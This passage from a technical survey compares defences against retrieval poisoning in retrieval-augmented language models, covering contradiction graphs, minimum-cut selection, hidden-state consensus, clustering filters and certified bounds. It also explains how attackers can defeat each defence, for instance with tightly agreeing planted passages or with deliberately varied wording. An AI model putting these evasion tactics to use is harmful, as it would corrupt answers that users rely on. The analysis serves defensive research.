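To test how much of the protection comes from detecting contradictions, they reversed each of the NLI model's verdicts with a probability of one half, which makes the graph random. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA and one planted instruction at rank 10, accuracy was 12 per cent with no defence, 51 per cent with the random graph and 60 per cent with the real one. With the instruction at rank 1, the figures were 49, 55 and 68 per cent. Detecting contradictions helped in both cases, but with the instruction at rank 10, most of the improvement remained without it, presumably because the system read fewer passages and broke ties in favour of high ranks.

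### Sampling from fifty passages

Fifty passages have about 10¹⁵ subsets, too many to check one by one, so for K = 50, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random groups of two passages and has the model answer the question from each group. It then builds a contradiction graph of the 20 groups instead of the 50 passages, finds the maximum independent set, and answers from the groups in that set. It again breaks ties by rank, ranking each group by the passages it contains.

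Each draw favours higher-ranked passages, with the chance of drawing the passage at rank i proportional to 0.9^(i−1). If the relevance filter keeps all fifty passages, that chance is 10 per cent for the first passage, 0.8 per cent for the 25th and 0.06 per cent for the 50th. Over 40 draws, the first passage is then almost certain to appear at least once, while the 25th has a chance of about 28 per cent and the 50th about 2 per cent. If the filter removes some passages, the chances of the others rise.

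Shen and colleagues found that, on RealtimeQA, a poisoned passage ended up in the final selection for 61 per cent of questions when it ranked first, 12 per cent when it ranked 25th and 0.8 per cent when it ranked last. The method resists low-ranked poison largely because it rarely reads low-ranked passages. For the same reason, it can miss a true answer that appears only in a low-ranked passage. If that passage ranks 40th, it has about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in any group.

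The size of the groups involves a trade-off similar to the one in RobustRAG. If poisoned passages have a share p of the total weight, a group of m passages is clean with probability

(1 − p)^m

When the first passage is poisoned, p is roughly 0.1, so an expected 81 per cent of pairs and 59 per cent of groups of five contain no poisoned passage. Larger groups give the model more evidence for each answer, but fewer of them are free of poisoned passages. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as groups grew when the poisoned passage ranked first or 25th. When it ranked last, slightly larger groups sometimes helped.

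They also tried weights that fall linearly from the first rank to the last, which gave slightly more protection against a poisoned first passage and slightly less against poisoned passages further down. Neither scheme is based on measurements of how reliable each rank is.

### Weighing agreement against contradiction

ReliabilityRAG treats every pair of answers as either contradictory or compatible. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the NLI model's probabilities directly, and counts agreement as well as contradiction. It also starts with one answer per passage and discards passages that yield nothing informative. It then gives each remaining pair of passages i and j an agreement score M_ij, based on the probability that one answer entails the other, and a conflict score C_ij, based on the probability that the answers contradict each other. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

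Entailment can depend on direction. The answer "29 May 1953" entails "1953", but not the reverse. RADAR takes the geometric mean of the probabilities in the two directions, so probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give an agreement score of only 0.31.

The method then looks for the labels y that minimise an energy function:

E(y) = Σ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σ M_ij |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The first sum runs over passages and the second over pairs of passages. The label yᵢ is 1 if the system keeps passage i and 0 if it drops it. Sᵢ is the gain from keeping the passage, so dropping it adds a penalty of Sᵢ. Fᵢ is the gain from dropping the passage, so keeping it adds a penalty of Fᵢ. The second sum adds a penalty whenever the system keeps one passage of a pair and drops the other, and this penalty is larger the more the two agree.

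The two gains are

Sᵢ = vᵢ · exp(−i/K)

Fᵢ = Σ C_ij vⱼ / Σ vⱼ

where both sums run over all passages j other than i. The centrality vᵢ is high if passage i agrees with other passages that are themselves central. To compute it, RADAR starts with equal scores, replaces each score by the agreement-weighted sum of all the scores, and repeats this ten times. (The result approximates the principal eigenvector of the matrix M.) It then rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The gain from keeping a passage is thus its centrality times a weight for its rank, and the gain from dropping it is its average conflict with the others, in which central passages count most.

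As a side effect, rescaling always gives the least central passage a centrality of zero, however well it agrees with the rest, so keeping it brings no gain in itself. If it conflicts with any other passage, only the penalty for separating it from similar passages can keep it in the selection.

Rank matters less in RADAR than in ReliabilityRAG's sampling. With fifty passages, RADAR's rank weight falls from 0.98 for the first passage to 0.37 for the last, a factor of less than three. ReliabilityRAG's sampling is about 175 times as likely to draw the first passage as the last.

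### Why a minimum cut gives the exact optimum

Checking every possible labelling would take as long as checking every subset. Chen and colleagues avoid this by turning the energy function into a network with a node for each passage, plus a source node and a sink node. An edge of capacity Sᵢ runs from the source to passage i, and an edge of capacity Fᵢ runs from passage i to the sink. Edges of capacity M_ij run in both directions between each pair of passages i and j.

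A cut divides the nodes into two groups, one containing the source and the other the sink. Its capacity is the total capacity of the edges that lead from the source's group to the sink's group. The passages in the source's group are the ones to keep. Each kept passage adds Fᵢ to the cut's capacity, because the cut severs its edge to the sink. Each dropped passage adds Sᵢ, because the cut severs its edge from the source. Each pair of passages that the cut separates adds M_ij. The total equals E(y), so the cut with the smallest capacity gives the labels with the lowest energy.

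By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the smallest capacity of any cut equals the largest flow that the network can carry from source to sink. Standard algorithms find this flow and use it to find the cut. The number of steps in the algorithm that Chen and colleagues use grows at most as K^3, compared with 2^K for checking every subset.

This works because no agreement score is negative, so the energy function can penalise separating two passages but never keeping them together. Finding the largest set without contradictions requires a penalty for keeping two incompatible passages. RADAR avoids needing this penalty by averaging each passage's conflicts into a single number, Fᵢ. It can therefore keep two passages that directly contradict each other if each agrees well enough with the rest.

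Chen and colleagues contrast their exact solution with earlier methods that rely on approximations. ReliabilityRAG approximates only when it samples, since it finds the exact maximum independent set for up to about 20 passages. In both methods, an exact solution to the mathematical problem may still consist of poisoned passages.

After the cut, RADAR computes an embedding of each kept answer and removes any whose average cosine similarity to the others is below 0.3. According to the published algorithm, the generator then receives the remaining passages in full.

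### Carrying the previous answer forward

RADAR also has a version for questions that users ask repeatedly while the true answer may change. It adds the previous answer to the network as a memory node, which the cut can keep or drop like any passage. The node has an edge to every new passage, with their agreement score as its capacity. Its edge from the source represents the belief that the old answer is still correct:

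S_old = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

The prior π is the old answer's average agreement with the passages of the previous round, and L is its average agreement with the new ones. The formula is Bayes' theorem with the added assumption that if L is the probability of seeing this much support for a correct answer, then 1 − L is the probability of seeing it for an incorrect one.

Suppose π is 0.7. If the new passages mostly support the old answer, with L = 0.8, the belief rises to 0.90. If L is 0.2, it falls to 0.37, and if L is exactly 0.5, it stays at 0.7. The edge to the sink has the same formula, with average conflict in place of average agreement.

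The assumption is questionable because agreement can be low for harmless reasons. Any L below 0.5 counts against the old answer, even if the new passages only state it in more or less detail. The separate edge for conflict reduces this problem, because an old answer that nothing contradicts is only weakly connected to the sink.

In RADAR, earlier rounds affect the current one only through the last answer. The word "Bayesian" may suggest that the method carries over the belief it has just computed, but after each round it calculates a new prior from the new answer and the current passages. Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes about one kilobyte of storage per question, compared with tens of megabytes for an archive of past passages. However, an earlier mistake can persist if the next cut does not remove the false answer.

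From the second round on, the generator receives the short answers that were kept instead of the passages. These include the old answer if it was kept, and the prompt tells the generator not to add to the answers or correct them. This brings back part of the loss that led Shen and colleagues to select passages, although whole answers preserve more than keywords do.

### Running times

Nearly all the extra time in these methods goes into answering from each passage separately. Xiang and colleagues ran RobustRAG with Mistral-7B on one A100, a data-centre GPU. With ten passages and four worked examples in the prompt, answering a RealtimeQA question took 1.68 seconds with keywords and 1.32 seconds with token probabilities, compared with 0.46 seconds for an undefended system. A biography took 14.90 seconds with keywords, 9.62 seconds with token probabilities and 7.69 seconds for the undefended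 system.

On the same kind of GPU and with the same model, Shen and colleagues measured a median of 0.61 seconds for ReliabilityRAG with ten passages, against 0.17 seconds without the defence. Generating the separate answers took 0.27 seconds, running the NLI model took 0.03 seconds, and finding the maximum independent set took less than a millisecond. With fifty passages and sampling, the total was 1.32 seconds, against 0.25 seconds without the defence. The steps they itemise account for only half of the 1.32 seconds. The relevance filter may explain the rest, if it involves generating a separate answer from each of the fifty passages.

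Chen and colleagues timed all three methods with DeepSeek, a much larger model. The table gives their averages in seconds per RealtimeQA question.

| | Undefended | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, K = 10 | – | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| NLI model, K = 10 | – | – | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Merging or selection, K = 10 | – | 0.0365 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| **Total, K = 10** | 2 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
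| Separate answers, K = 50 | – | 86 | 41 | 86 |
| NLI model, K = 50 | – | – | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Merging or selection, K = 50 | – | 0.0945 | 0.1072 | 0.0025 |
| **Total, K = 50** | 2 | 94 | 43 | 87 |

Each separate answer took about two seconds, and judging by the totals, the system seems to have requested them one after another. Requesting them at once would greatly shorten the wait, though the operator would still pay for every request. ReliabilityRAG was faster with fifty passages because it needed answers from only 20 groups. The minimum cut on fifty passages was about forty times as fast as the search for an independent set among 20 groups, but the difference of about a tenth of a second hardly matters in a total of 43 seconds.

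Times from different papers are not comparable. Tan and colleagues report a time for RobustRAG roughly 16 times as long as the longest that Xiang and colleagues report for short answers with the same model. The ratio of defended to undefended time within one paper is a better guide. With ten passages, this ratio was between 1.2 and 4 in the tests on a single A100 and about 10 in the tests with DeepSeek.

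### When contradiction is a matter of degree

ReliabilityRAG and RADAR can choose differently when the clean passages nearly agree. Suppose the question is how high Mount Everest is, and five passages lead to the answers below. Passages 1 and 4 are poisoned, and the NLI scores are invented for the example. The agreement score is 0.4 between any two clean answers and 0.7 between the two poisoned ones. The conflict score is 0.9 between any clean answer and any poisoned one, but only 0.05 between passage 5 and each of passages 2 and 3. An NLI model might score the conflict between "8,849 metres" and "8,848 metres" at 0.45 or at 0.55.

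| Rank | Answer | S | F if the score is 0.45 | F if the score is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poisoned) | 8,611 metres | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8,849 metres | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8,848 metres | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 (poisoned) | about 8,600 metres | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | almost 8,850 metres | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the score between passages 2 and 3 is 0.45, the graph in ReliabilityRAG has no edge between them, so the largest consistent set is {2, 3, 5}, which contains all the clean passages. At 0.55 the edge appears, and no consistent set has more than two members. The sets {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 5} tie, and ReliabilityRAG chooses {1, 4} because it contains the top-ranked passage. This small change in one score replaces three clean passages with two poisoned ones, even though most of the passages are clean.

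RADAR keeps {2, 3, 5} in both cases. The energy of that choice rises from 0.55 to 0.65, still far below the energy of dropping all five passages, which is 1.59.

But RADAR can also fail, when a few planted passages agree strongly with one another. When it calculates centrality, a group of g passages that all agree at a score of m has a strength of (g − 1)m, and the strongest group becomes central. The clean group has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the poisoned one 0.7. If the attacker makes both planted passages lead to "8,611 metres", their agreement might rise to 0.95, which would make the poisoned group stronger. RADAR would then keep passages 1 and 4 and drop the other three. ReliabilityRAG, with the uncertain score at 0.45, would still keep the clean passages, because it does not use how strongly passages agree.

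The danger to ReliabilityRAG is probably less common with short answers, since Shen and colleagues found that most contradiction scores were near 0 or 1. An attacker can more easily create the danger to RADAR, because planted passages can repeat a single phrase while independent writers describe the same fact in different ways.

ReliabilityRAG works only if clean passages do not contradict each other, though they may have little in common. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may fail for ambiguous questions with several valid answers. The method also requires each passage to mean the same thing alone as it does beside others, because a planted passage could lead to a harmless answer when the model reads it alone and a false one when the model reads it with others. RADAR can tolerate some contradiction, but it requires the clean passages to agree with each other more strongly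 than the poisoned ones do. Chen and colleagues trace the failures they analyse to this assumption, which did not hold when correct evidence was scarce or a larger group of passages agreed on an incomplete answer.

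## Whether agreement among passages is a sign of truth or of coordination

PRA-RAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR all treat a tight group of passages as the honest majority and the passages outside it as suspect. Other defences remove the tight group, because passages an attacker plants for one purpose tend to be more alike than passages by independent authors. Both approaches are sensible, but they can lead to opposite choices from the same passages.

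### Keeping the tight group

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, also keep the passages nearest a consensus, but they look for it in a different place. They argue that an attacker controls the text of a passage but not the effect of a false claim on the internal state of a model that the attacker cannot query. Their system therefore uses a surrogate encoder, a second model that processes each passage before the generator does. The default is BGE-M3, an open embedding model. With ten passages, the procedure runs as follows:

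1. Give the encoder the question alone and record its hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed by the last token.
2. Do the same for each passage together with the question, and subtract the hidden state from step 1. The difference is the shift that the passage causes.
3. Keep only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one passage, and shorten any unusually long shifts.
4. Subtract the average shift from each one.
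5. Find the geometric median of the results and measure each passage's cosine distance from it.
6. Measure each passage's average cosine distance from its four nearest neighbours.
7. Combine the two distances into one score, and keep the five passages with the lowest scores.

Step 4 removes the shared topic by subtracting the average. Ten passages about Everest all shift the hidden state in a similar direction because they are about Everest, and the subtraction leaves only their differences. The geometric median in step 5 is the point with the smallest total distance to the others. Like the centre of PRA-RAG's ball, it is less sensitive to outliers than an average. Step 6 is meant to catch a planted passage that points in roughly the same direction as the median but has no clean passages near it.

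In symbols, if zᵢ is what remains of passage i's shift after step 4, c is the geometric median and Nᵢ is the set of passage i's m nearest neighbours, the score is

dᵢ = (1 − λ)(1 − cos(zᵢ, c)) + (λ/m) Σ (1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ))

where the sum runs over the passages j in Nᵢ. The weight λ is larger when the neighbour distances vary more from passage to passage than the distances from the median do. Neither distance can exceed 2, so the score can't either. Yet the worked examples in the paper list scores as high as 3.96, so the code behind them probably differs from the published formula.

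The published algorithm also includes an adaptive radius. Let R be the fifth-lowest of the ten scores. A passage qualifies if its score is at most

(1 + 1/(1 + σ)) R

where σ measures how widely the scores vary. The radius lies between R and 2R. If more than half the passages qualify, rounding up, the system keeps only that many, starting with the lowest scores. But the radius is never smaller than R, so at least five of the ten passages always qualify and the cap always decides. The radius therefore never changes what the generator reads. Quan and colleagues report that removing it raised the ASR, which is hard to explain unless their replacement was sometimes smaller than R.

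The paper reports that the filter wrongly flagged only 1 to 6 per cent of clean passages, but that figure counts passages outside the radius and omits those removed by the cap alone. With one planted passage among ten, the cap removes at least four of the nine clean ones, or 44 per cent.

### Removing the tight group

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means clustering to split the passages into two groups. The algorithm assigns each passage to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its passages, and repeats. TrustRAG treats the denser group as suspect, but before removing it, checks how much wording its passages share. It measures this with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. If the passages share little wording, the group probably mixes a planted passage with clean ones, so TrustRAG keeps the group.

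This first stage deliberately leaves a lone planted passage in place for the second stage to handle. In the second stage, the generator writes down what it can recall from training about the question, compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting information, and answers from the source it rates more reliable. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions and a single planted passage, the ASR was 73 per cent with no defence, 50 per cent with clustering alone and 9 per cent with both stages. When Zhou and colleagues doubled the poison rate, the ASR was 93 per cent with no defence and 2 per cent with clustering alone. The second stage benefited from the model's ability to answer 70 per cent of these questions correctly with no passages at all.

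GuardRAG relies on clustering without consulting the generator's memory. *GuardRAG* describes these steps:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of the usual five.
2. If two passages have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, drop the lower-ranked one.
3. Find the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and set a threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them.
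4. Merge the closest passages into clusters, and stop when the average distance between any two clusters exceeds the threshold.
5. Give every cluster of three or more passages a suspicion score, and remove the cluster with the highest score.

The score is

S = cos(q, μ) · log(|C| + 1) / σ

Here q is the question's embedding, μ is the centre of the cluster, |C| is the number of passages in it, and σ is now their average distance from the centre. (The published formula adds a small constant to σ to avoid division by zero.) The rule treats a cluster as more suspicious if it is relevant, large and compact, but good evidence also tends to have these properties. Because the rule has no minimum score, GuardRAG removes a cluster whenever there is one with three or more passages, even if nobody has attacked the question. The main safeguard is an upper limit of 0.702 on the threshold, which is 80 per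 cent of the average distance between clean passages in a sample of 300 questions. If the gap in step 3 gives a higher value, GuardRAG forms no clusters.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which first estimates how many passages are planted and then decides which ones. For questions that one passage can answer, it splits the passages into two clusters and finds the five most prominent words in the retrieved text. If more than half the passages contain at least three of these words, the estimate is the size of the larger cluster; otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one.

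RAGDefender then removes as many passages as the smaller cluster contains, though not necessarily the same ones. It lists the most similar pairs of passages, taking as many pairs as a group of that size would contain (six pairs for four passages). It then removes the passages that appear most often in these pairs, giving more weight to closer pairs. The smaller cluster always has at least one member, so the method removes at least one passage for every question handled this way, even when all the passages are clean. For HotpotQA, where an answer needs several passages, RAGDefender instead estimates the number to remove by counting the passages that are unusually similar to the rest.

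*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also treats close similarity as suspicious, but it checks the whole collection before retrieval. It clusters all the documents and excludes those too close to the centre of a cluster.

### How often a tight group is planted

Planted passages tend to form tight groups. In 896 of the 900 combinations of question and attack that *GuardRAG* examined, the planted passages were closer on average to each other than to the clean ones. In 862, the clustering put all the planted passages into one group. These figures measure how often planted passages form tight groups, but the chance that a tight group is planted also depends on how often clean passages form such groups and how often attacks occur.

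In the paper's tests on unattacked questions, GuardRAG's cluster rule removed an average of 0.80 passages per question. Each removed cluster has between three and ten members, so the rule must have removed one on between 8 and 27 per cent of questions. If attackers targeted one question in a hundred and GuardRAG caught every attack, about eight out of nine removed clusters would be clean, even at the low end of this range. Tightness alone would then be weak evidence of an attack, though removing tight clusters may still be worthwhile if losing a clean one does little harm.

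Experiments on the two approaches mostly used different proportions of planted passages. Quan and colleagues usually planted one passage among ten, which left clean passages with a large majority. *GuardRAG* used three or five among ten, and Kim and colleagues planted one to six times as many passages as there were clean ones. Each defence therefore did well mostly in conditions that suited its assumption.

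### Four retrieved sets

The table shows where the approaches differ on four sets of ten passages. The outcomes are predicted from the published rules, not measured, and for TrustRAG they cover only the clustering stage.

| Retrieved passages | RAGSentinel | GuardRAG | TrustRAG | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted, nine clean | Removes the planted one and four clean ones | Keeps the planted one | Keeps the planted one | Usually keeps the planted one |
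| Four near-identical planted, six clean | May keep all four | Removes all four, or all but one | Removes all four | Removes all four |
| Four copies of one news report, six other clean | May keep all four | Removes all four, or all but one | Removes all four | Removes all four |
| Six that name the Nile as the longest river, four that name the Amazon | Keeps five that name the Nile | Removes those that name the Nile | Depends on their wording | Removes four or six, mostly from the tighter side |

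RAGSentinel works best against a lone planted passage, provided the clean passages resemble each other. Methods that look for groups work poorly against one. *GuardRAG* acknowledges that the pattern may be too weak to detect when only a few planted passages are retrieved. The minimum cluster size of three also means that one or two planted passages escape detection unless they join a cluster with clean ones.

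A defence that treats agreement as a sign of coordination can remove the clean passages and keep the planted one, which is worse than missing the attack. Suppose that nine clean passages name Everest in similar terms and the planted one, which names Fuji, lies apart from them. If the largest gap separates the nine from the one, GuardRAG would treat the nine as a suspicious cluster and remove them all. RAGDefender could do the same. If the nine passages share words such as "Everest", "highest" and "metres", it would take the larger cluster's size as its estimate and remove nine passages, leaving only the planted one. TrustRAG's wording check would probably prevent this, because independent authors seldom use the same sequences of words.

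RAGSentinel has limits even in its best case, because a passage can be an outlier for harmless reasons. In one example from Quan and colleagues, the question was at what age people can withdraw money from an American retirement account. A clean page that only listed common questions scored 1.95, further from the consensus than one of the two planted passages, at 1.84. In another example, about a television episode, the passage nearest the consensus described an educational video on teenage love.

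### Four planted passages that agree

Four planted passages among ten still leave an honest majority, but this may not be enough for RAGSentinel. Suppose that the four planted passages cause identical shifts, and that the six clean ones differ from each other as much as they differ from the planted ones. If no shift needs shortening, the formulas give these distances:

| | Distance from the median | Average distance from four neighbours |
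|---|---|---|
| Each planted passage | 0 | 0.36 |
| Each clean passage | 1.43 | 0.98 |

RAGSentinel would keep all four planted passages and one clean passage. The geometric median lies close to the planted group because four points in the same place affect it more than six points in different directions. The neighbour test also favours the planted passages, since each has three copies of itself among its four nearest neighbours.

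The median favours the clean passages in this arrangement only if the planted ones are at least about 1.6 times as far from the clean passages as the clean passages are from each other. With only one planted passage, any ratio above 1 is enough. The distances in *GuardRAG* imply average ratios between 0.88 and 1.24, depending on the attack and the question set. Those distances come from ordinary embeddings, and the shifts that RAGSentinel measures may separate planted passages from clean ones better. Even so, Quan and colleagues found that once four or more of the ten passages were planted, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

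The methods that remove tight groups do much better here. RAGDefender is most precise if it estimates four planted passages, because the six closest pairs are then exactly the pairs within the planted group. GuardRAG's result depends on how alike the planted passages are. If their similarity is 0.98 or higher, step 2 leaves only one of them, and the cluster rule can't remove a lone passage. The context then contains one planted passage out of seven, instead of four out of ten. The PoisonedRAG passages in the paper's tests were less alike, at an average distance of 0.35 to 0.38, while a similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2. Most of them would therefore remain after step 2 for the cluster rule to remove together.

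An attacker can also write passages that don't cluster tightly. Quan and colleagues point out that TrustRAG's clustering fails when planted passages come from two different attacks and don't form a coherent cluster. *GuardRAG* tested an attacker who wrote 15 passages for each question and used feedback from the defence to choose five that lay further apart. GuardRAG then removed 72 per cent of the planted passages. In a milder test, the attacker split five passages into groups of three and two, and GuardRAG removed 99 per cent. Because GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, the two groups must usually have merged, so the test shows little about attacks whose groups stay separate.

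The contradiction graph of Shen and colleagues compares only the answers that passages lead to, so it works even when planted passages are far apart in embedding space. An attacker therefore gains no advantage against it by varying the wording, but planted passages that lead to the same answer still support each other. An attacker who knows which defence is in use would write similar passages against RAGSentinel and varied ones against GuardRAG.

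### Four copies of one news report

Now suppose the question is who won yesterday's election in a small town. Four newspapers have printed the same agency report, which names the winner, and the other six passages give background. If the embeddings are arranged as in the previous case, a rule that uses only embeddings must make the same choice. Keeping the group would preserve the true answer here but also the false one in the previous case, and removing it would discard both, so no choice of thresholds can make the rule right in both cases.

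TrustRAG's check on wording doesn't help either. It keeps clean passages because independent authors use different words, but copies share nearly all their words, so the clustering stage removes them. The generator then has to rely on what it learned in training, which includes nothing about yesterday's election.

Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. If each of four reporters working separately had a one in ten chance of naming the wrong winner, the chance of all four being wrong would be one in 10,000. If three of them copied the fourth, the chance would be one in ten. The copies add no evidence, but they are no reason to distrust the original, so all four should count as one source. RAGSentinel, as published, has no step that does this, so an honest mistake in one agency report could count four times towards the consensus.

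GuardRAG does this in step 2, but only for near-exact copies. When such copies of correct passages were added to clean retrievals, GuardRAG removed an average of 2.22 duplicates per question, and accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. When paraphrases were added instead, step 2 removed none, the cluster rule removed 3.56 passages per question, and accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The paper lists among its limitations that closely related clean passages can look like coordinated poison. Newspapers often rewrite agency reports before printing them, so paraphrases may be the more realistic test.

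The publisher and publication date of each passage could help distinguish a widely reprinted story from a set of planted pages, though an attacker could spread the pages over several sites. None of the four methods uses this information.

### Two honest camps that disagree

Most reference works name the Nile as the world's longest river, but some researchers measure the Amazon as longer. A good answer would mention the dispute, so the generator needs at least one passage from each side.

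RAGSentinel would probably give the generator passages from only one side. If the ten passages differed only in the river they named, subtracting the average shift would leave the two groups' shifts pointing in exactly opposite directions. The cosine distance between the groups would then be 2, the maximum, however small the original difference was. Real passages also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect, but the method is designed to bring out differences in what passages claim. RAGSentinel would keep five of the six passages that name the Nile, and the generator would have no sign of the disagreement.

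GuardRAG would probably remove the majority instead. If the Nile passages and the Amazon passages form separate clusters that are equally relevant and compact, their suspicion scores differ only because of size. The size factor is log 7 for the six Nile passages and log 5 for the four Amazon passages, so the Nile cluster scores 21 per cent higher and GuardRAG removes it. The generator would then name the Amazon, whereas with the other defence it would name the Nile from the same ten passages, even though nobody had attacked the question. *GuardRAG* tests clean copies and paraphrases but not clean passages that disagree.

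The two sides of a dispute may also end up in a single cluster, because they share everything except the disputed fact. *GuardRAG* describes such a case, in which the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County, and four clean ones named Lehigh County, which is correct. The threshold was 0.697, just below the limit of 0.702, and all nine passages formed one cluster. GuardRAG removed the cluster, leaving the generator with a page of apartment listings. The generator still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory.

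## What the guarantees cover

PRA-RAG, ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel all rely on the majority of passages, and each has a mathematical proof that shows when this is justified. PRA-RAG's proof bounds how far poisoned passages can move the selected embedding. ReliabilityRAG's proof bounds the probability that a poisoned passage is among those kept. RAGSentinel's proof gives conditions under which every kept passage is clean. None of the proofs shows that the final answer is correct, and most require much more than for the majority of passages to be clean.

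### The argument for PRA-RAG

The case for PRA-RAG rests on three premises:

1. More than half of the subsets contain no poisoned passage.
2. The clean subsets lie close together, and the subsets with a poisoned passage lie apart from them.
3. If poisoning moves the selected embedding only a little, the generator still gives the right answer.

Anyone who knows K, n and ε can check the first premise by counting. The second depends on the passages, and the third on the generator.

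In the main text, Tan and colleagues call their method's robustness "distribution-free", meaning that it needs only the first premise and holds even when clean and poisoned embeddings are very close. In an appendix, they also assume the second premise and call it necessary for selecting clean passages. These statements seem to conflict, and are compatible only if they concern different results. The limit on how far the selection can move needs only the first premise, but it does not imply that the selected passages are clean.

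### Counting the clean subsets

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. If ε of the K passages are poisoned, C(K − ε, n) subsets are clean, so the first premise is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

With eight passages, the counts are as follows.

| n | All subsets | Clean if ε = 1 | Clean if ε = 2 | Clean if ε = 3 | Largest ε allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
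| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

With the default of three passages per subset, PRA-RAG's guarantee allows only one poisoned passage out of eight, because a poisoned passage spoils every subset it belongs to. If the guarantee only required most of the eight passages to be clean, it would allow three poisoned ones. The main experiments stay within the limit by poisoning one passage. Tan and colleagues describe this as 20 per cent of the passages, but 20 per cent of eight is 1.6, which they round down to one.

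Planting many passages is costly, but at the default setting two are enough to exceed the limit.

Retrieving more passages raises the limit, and enlarging the subsets lowers it. The next table gives the largest ε that the condition allows.

| K | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

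For large K, the share of clean subsets is close to (1 − ε/K)ⁿ, so the poisoned share of passages must stay below 1 − 2^(−1/n) for most subsets to be clean. This limit is 50 per cent for single passages, 29 per cent for pairs, 21 per cent for subsets of three and 13 per cent for subsets of five.

Some of the paper's experiments don't meet the theorem's condition that a majority of subsets be clean. With 20 passages, four of them poisoned, only 560 of the 1,140 subsets of three are clean, 11 short of a majority. For subsets of four and five, the clean share falls to 38 and 28 per cent. The theorem therefore can't explain the low attack success rate in these runs.

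### Why the selection can move only so far

The proof depends on the fact that two majorities of the same collection must share a member. Let X be the retrieved set without an attack, and X′ the set after an attacker has replaced at most ε of its passages. F(X) and F(X′) are the centres that the rule selects from each. Define R as the smallest radius at which the ball around F(X) still contains more than half of the subsets of X′, whatever the attacker plants. The argument then has four steps:

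1. By definition, the ball of radius R around F(X) contains more than half of the subsets of X′.
2. F(X′) is the centre of the smallest ball that does so. Call its radius r. Since the ball in step 1 also contains a majority, r is at most R.
3. Both balls contain more than half of the same collection, so at least one subset w lies in both.
4. By the triangle inequality, the distance from F(X) to F(X′) is at most the distance from F(X) to w plus the distance from w to F(X′).

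Therefore

d(F(X), F(X′)) ≤ R + r ≤ 2R

The argument is distribution-free in the sense that it works for any arrangement of the embeddings. The number of clean subsets affects only the size of R. An attacker could place every subset with a planted passage as far away as possible, so the majority in step 1 has to come from clean subsets, which the attacker can't alter. If fewer than half of the subsets are clean, no useful R exists.

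PRA-RAG's approximate centre can double the radius. In step 2, r may then be as large as twice R̂, the counterpart of R for the approximate centre, so the bound becomes

d(F(X), F(X′)) ≤ R̂ + 2R̂ = 3R̂

This is the certified deviation. (The factor of 3 is needed only if the selected subset contains a passage that the two sets do not share. Otherwise the same subset is a candidate in both, r is at most R̂, and the factor is 2.)

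An operator has only the poisoned set X′, but can still compute the bound, because X also differs from X′ by at most ε passages. The algorithm sorts the distances from the selected subset to all the others and finds the radius that takes in

⌊L/2⌋ + 1 + [C(K, n) − C(K − ε, n)]

subsets, where L is again the total. The term in brackets is the number of subsets an attacker can affect. After removing that many from the ball, a majority must remain. At the default setting this comes to 28 + 1 + 21, so the ball has to include 50 of the 56 subsets.

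For 20 passages with four poisoned and subsets of three, the formula requires 1,151 subsets, but only 1,140 exist. Tan and colleagues still report certified deviations between 0.83 and 1.21 radians for their runs with 20 passages, so those figures must come from some other calculation.

The earlier five-passage example shows how loose the bound can be. Its poisoned passage pointed at 60 degrees, and the rule selected the clean passages at 4 and 6 degrees. With K = 5 and n = 2, the ball must include all ten subsets. The farthest is 37.7 degrees away, so the certified deviation is 113 degrees. If the poisoned passage had displaced a clean one pointing between 0 and 10 degrees, the true shift would have been at most 6 degrees.

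### What a bound of one to two radians rules out

The paper's measure of robustness, PAD, is the certified deviation averaged over questions. In the main tests under attack, it ranges from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. Embeddings at a right angle are 1.57 radians apart, and those pointing in opposite directions are 3.14 radians apart. Every value for Vicuna-7B under attack exceeds 1.7 radians. A bound that large excludes almost nothing, because embeddings of ordinary text seldom point in opposite directions.

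Smaller values are not much more informative. With Mistral-7B under PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, PAD is 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees), which corresponds to an R̂ of about 23 degrees. For a typical question, 50 of the 56 subsets therefore lie within 23 degrees of the selected one. Only 35 subsets are clean, so at least 15 of those 50 contain the poisoned passage. Selecting one of these poisoned subsets would move the selected embedding by at most a third of the permitted distance, so the bound does not rule out selecting a poisoned subset.

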